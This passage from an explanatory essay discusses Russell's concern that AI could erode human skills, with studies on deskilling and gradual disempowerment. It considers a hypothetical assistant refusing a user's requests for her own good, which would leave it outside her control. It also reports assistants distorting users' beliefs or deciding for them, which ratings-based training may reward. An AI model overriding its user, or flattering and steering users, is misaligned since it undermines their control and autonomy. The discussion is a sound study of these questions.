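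He calls this a tragedy of the commons. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and learning to run the waterworks takes each of them 5 units of effort. Each person who learns makes the town a little safer, which is worth 0.01 units of effort to every resident. Harriet, one of the residents, would spend 5 units and get back only 0.01, so she leaves the waterworks to the machines. Everyone else reasons the same way. Yet if all 1,000 had learned, each would have spent 5 units and gained 10.

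Russell illustrates human enfeeblement with fiction. In the film *WALL-E*, people live on a cruise ship that machines run for them. E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" is about a Machine that meets every human need. Its users understand it less and less, engineering turns into ritual, and when the Machine begins to break down, nobody can repair it. The hero, Kuno, sees what is happening but can't prevent it. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* describes his mother, Vashti, as willingly giving up control and taking comfort in the Machine's decrees.

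People learn some skills because they enjoy them. They still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and still climb mountains that a helicopter could reach. So Russell's forecast is too gloomy about skills people enjoy. It is more plausible for dull but vital ones like water treatment, which few people would study as a hobby.

### What if people prefer the convenience?

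Russell answers that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help because people value their own competence, just as a parent lets a child struggle with shoelaces the parent could easily tie. But he concedes that, unlike children, who can't switch their parents off, "myopic, lazy humans" can overrule their machines.

Suppose Robbie can do Harriet's accounts, which saves her effort worth 1 a week. After a year she will have forgotten how to do them, and losing the skill would be worth −80 to her. The year's saved effort is worth 52, so the net effect is −28 and Robbie should decline. But he can't work this out without knowing about the 80, and Harriet's weekly requests show him only that she likes having her accounts done. If he declines anyway and she insists, he has to choose between her long-term interests and her instructions. If he gives way, she loses the skill, and if he refuses,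 he is no longer under her control in the way that the off-switch game was meant to ensure.

Vashti is a harder case. If she has thought about it and really prefers comfort, losing her skills doesn't make her worse off, and under the first principle Robbie should give her the life she has. Robbie might still hold back for the sake of other people, who need somebody to understand the waterworks, but then he would be asking her to make a sacrifice for them. Russell concludes that the solution is cultural, not technical. He wants a movement that makes people value autonomy and ability, which he likens to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos, and says superintelligent machines might have to help. This would mean changing people's preferences on a global scale, which he urged "extreme caution" about in the previous chapter.

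An experiment with current systems suggests that AI can avoid weakening people's skills if it withholds some help. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers, and a third had only books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving version by 127 percent. In a later exam without any help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the book group, while those who had received hints did about as well as the book group. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, so a machine that asked them about their progress would have got the wrong answer.

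Adults learning a new skill can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and were not significantly faster. How they used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked for explanations generally scored well and those who had it write the code generally scored badly.

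Some evidence suggests that experts also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. So quick a decline is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and something else, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed.

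None of these studies lasted long enough to show a society losing its knowledge, and people who forget a skill can often relearn it while there are still teachers. The evidence on what users prefer is less comforting. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues automatically searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs or making value judgements and decisions for them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm. Training an assistant on these ratings will tend to make it less likely to hold back from this behaviour, and a company that avoids such training may lose customers to rivals whose assistants are more obliging.

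Even people who keep their skills could lose their influence. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a later argument that this could happen without any machine seeking power. As machines compete better in work, decision-making, art and companionship, institutions need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Russell's cultural movement might persuade Harriet to learn how the waterworks operate, but it wouldn't give the company that runs them a reason to ask for her opinion.
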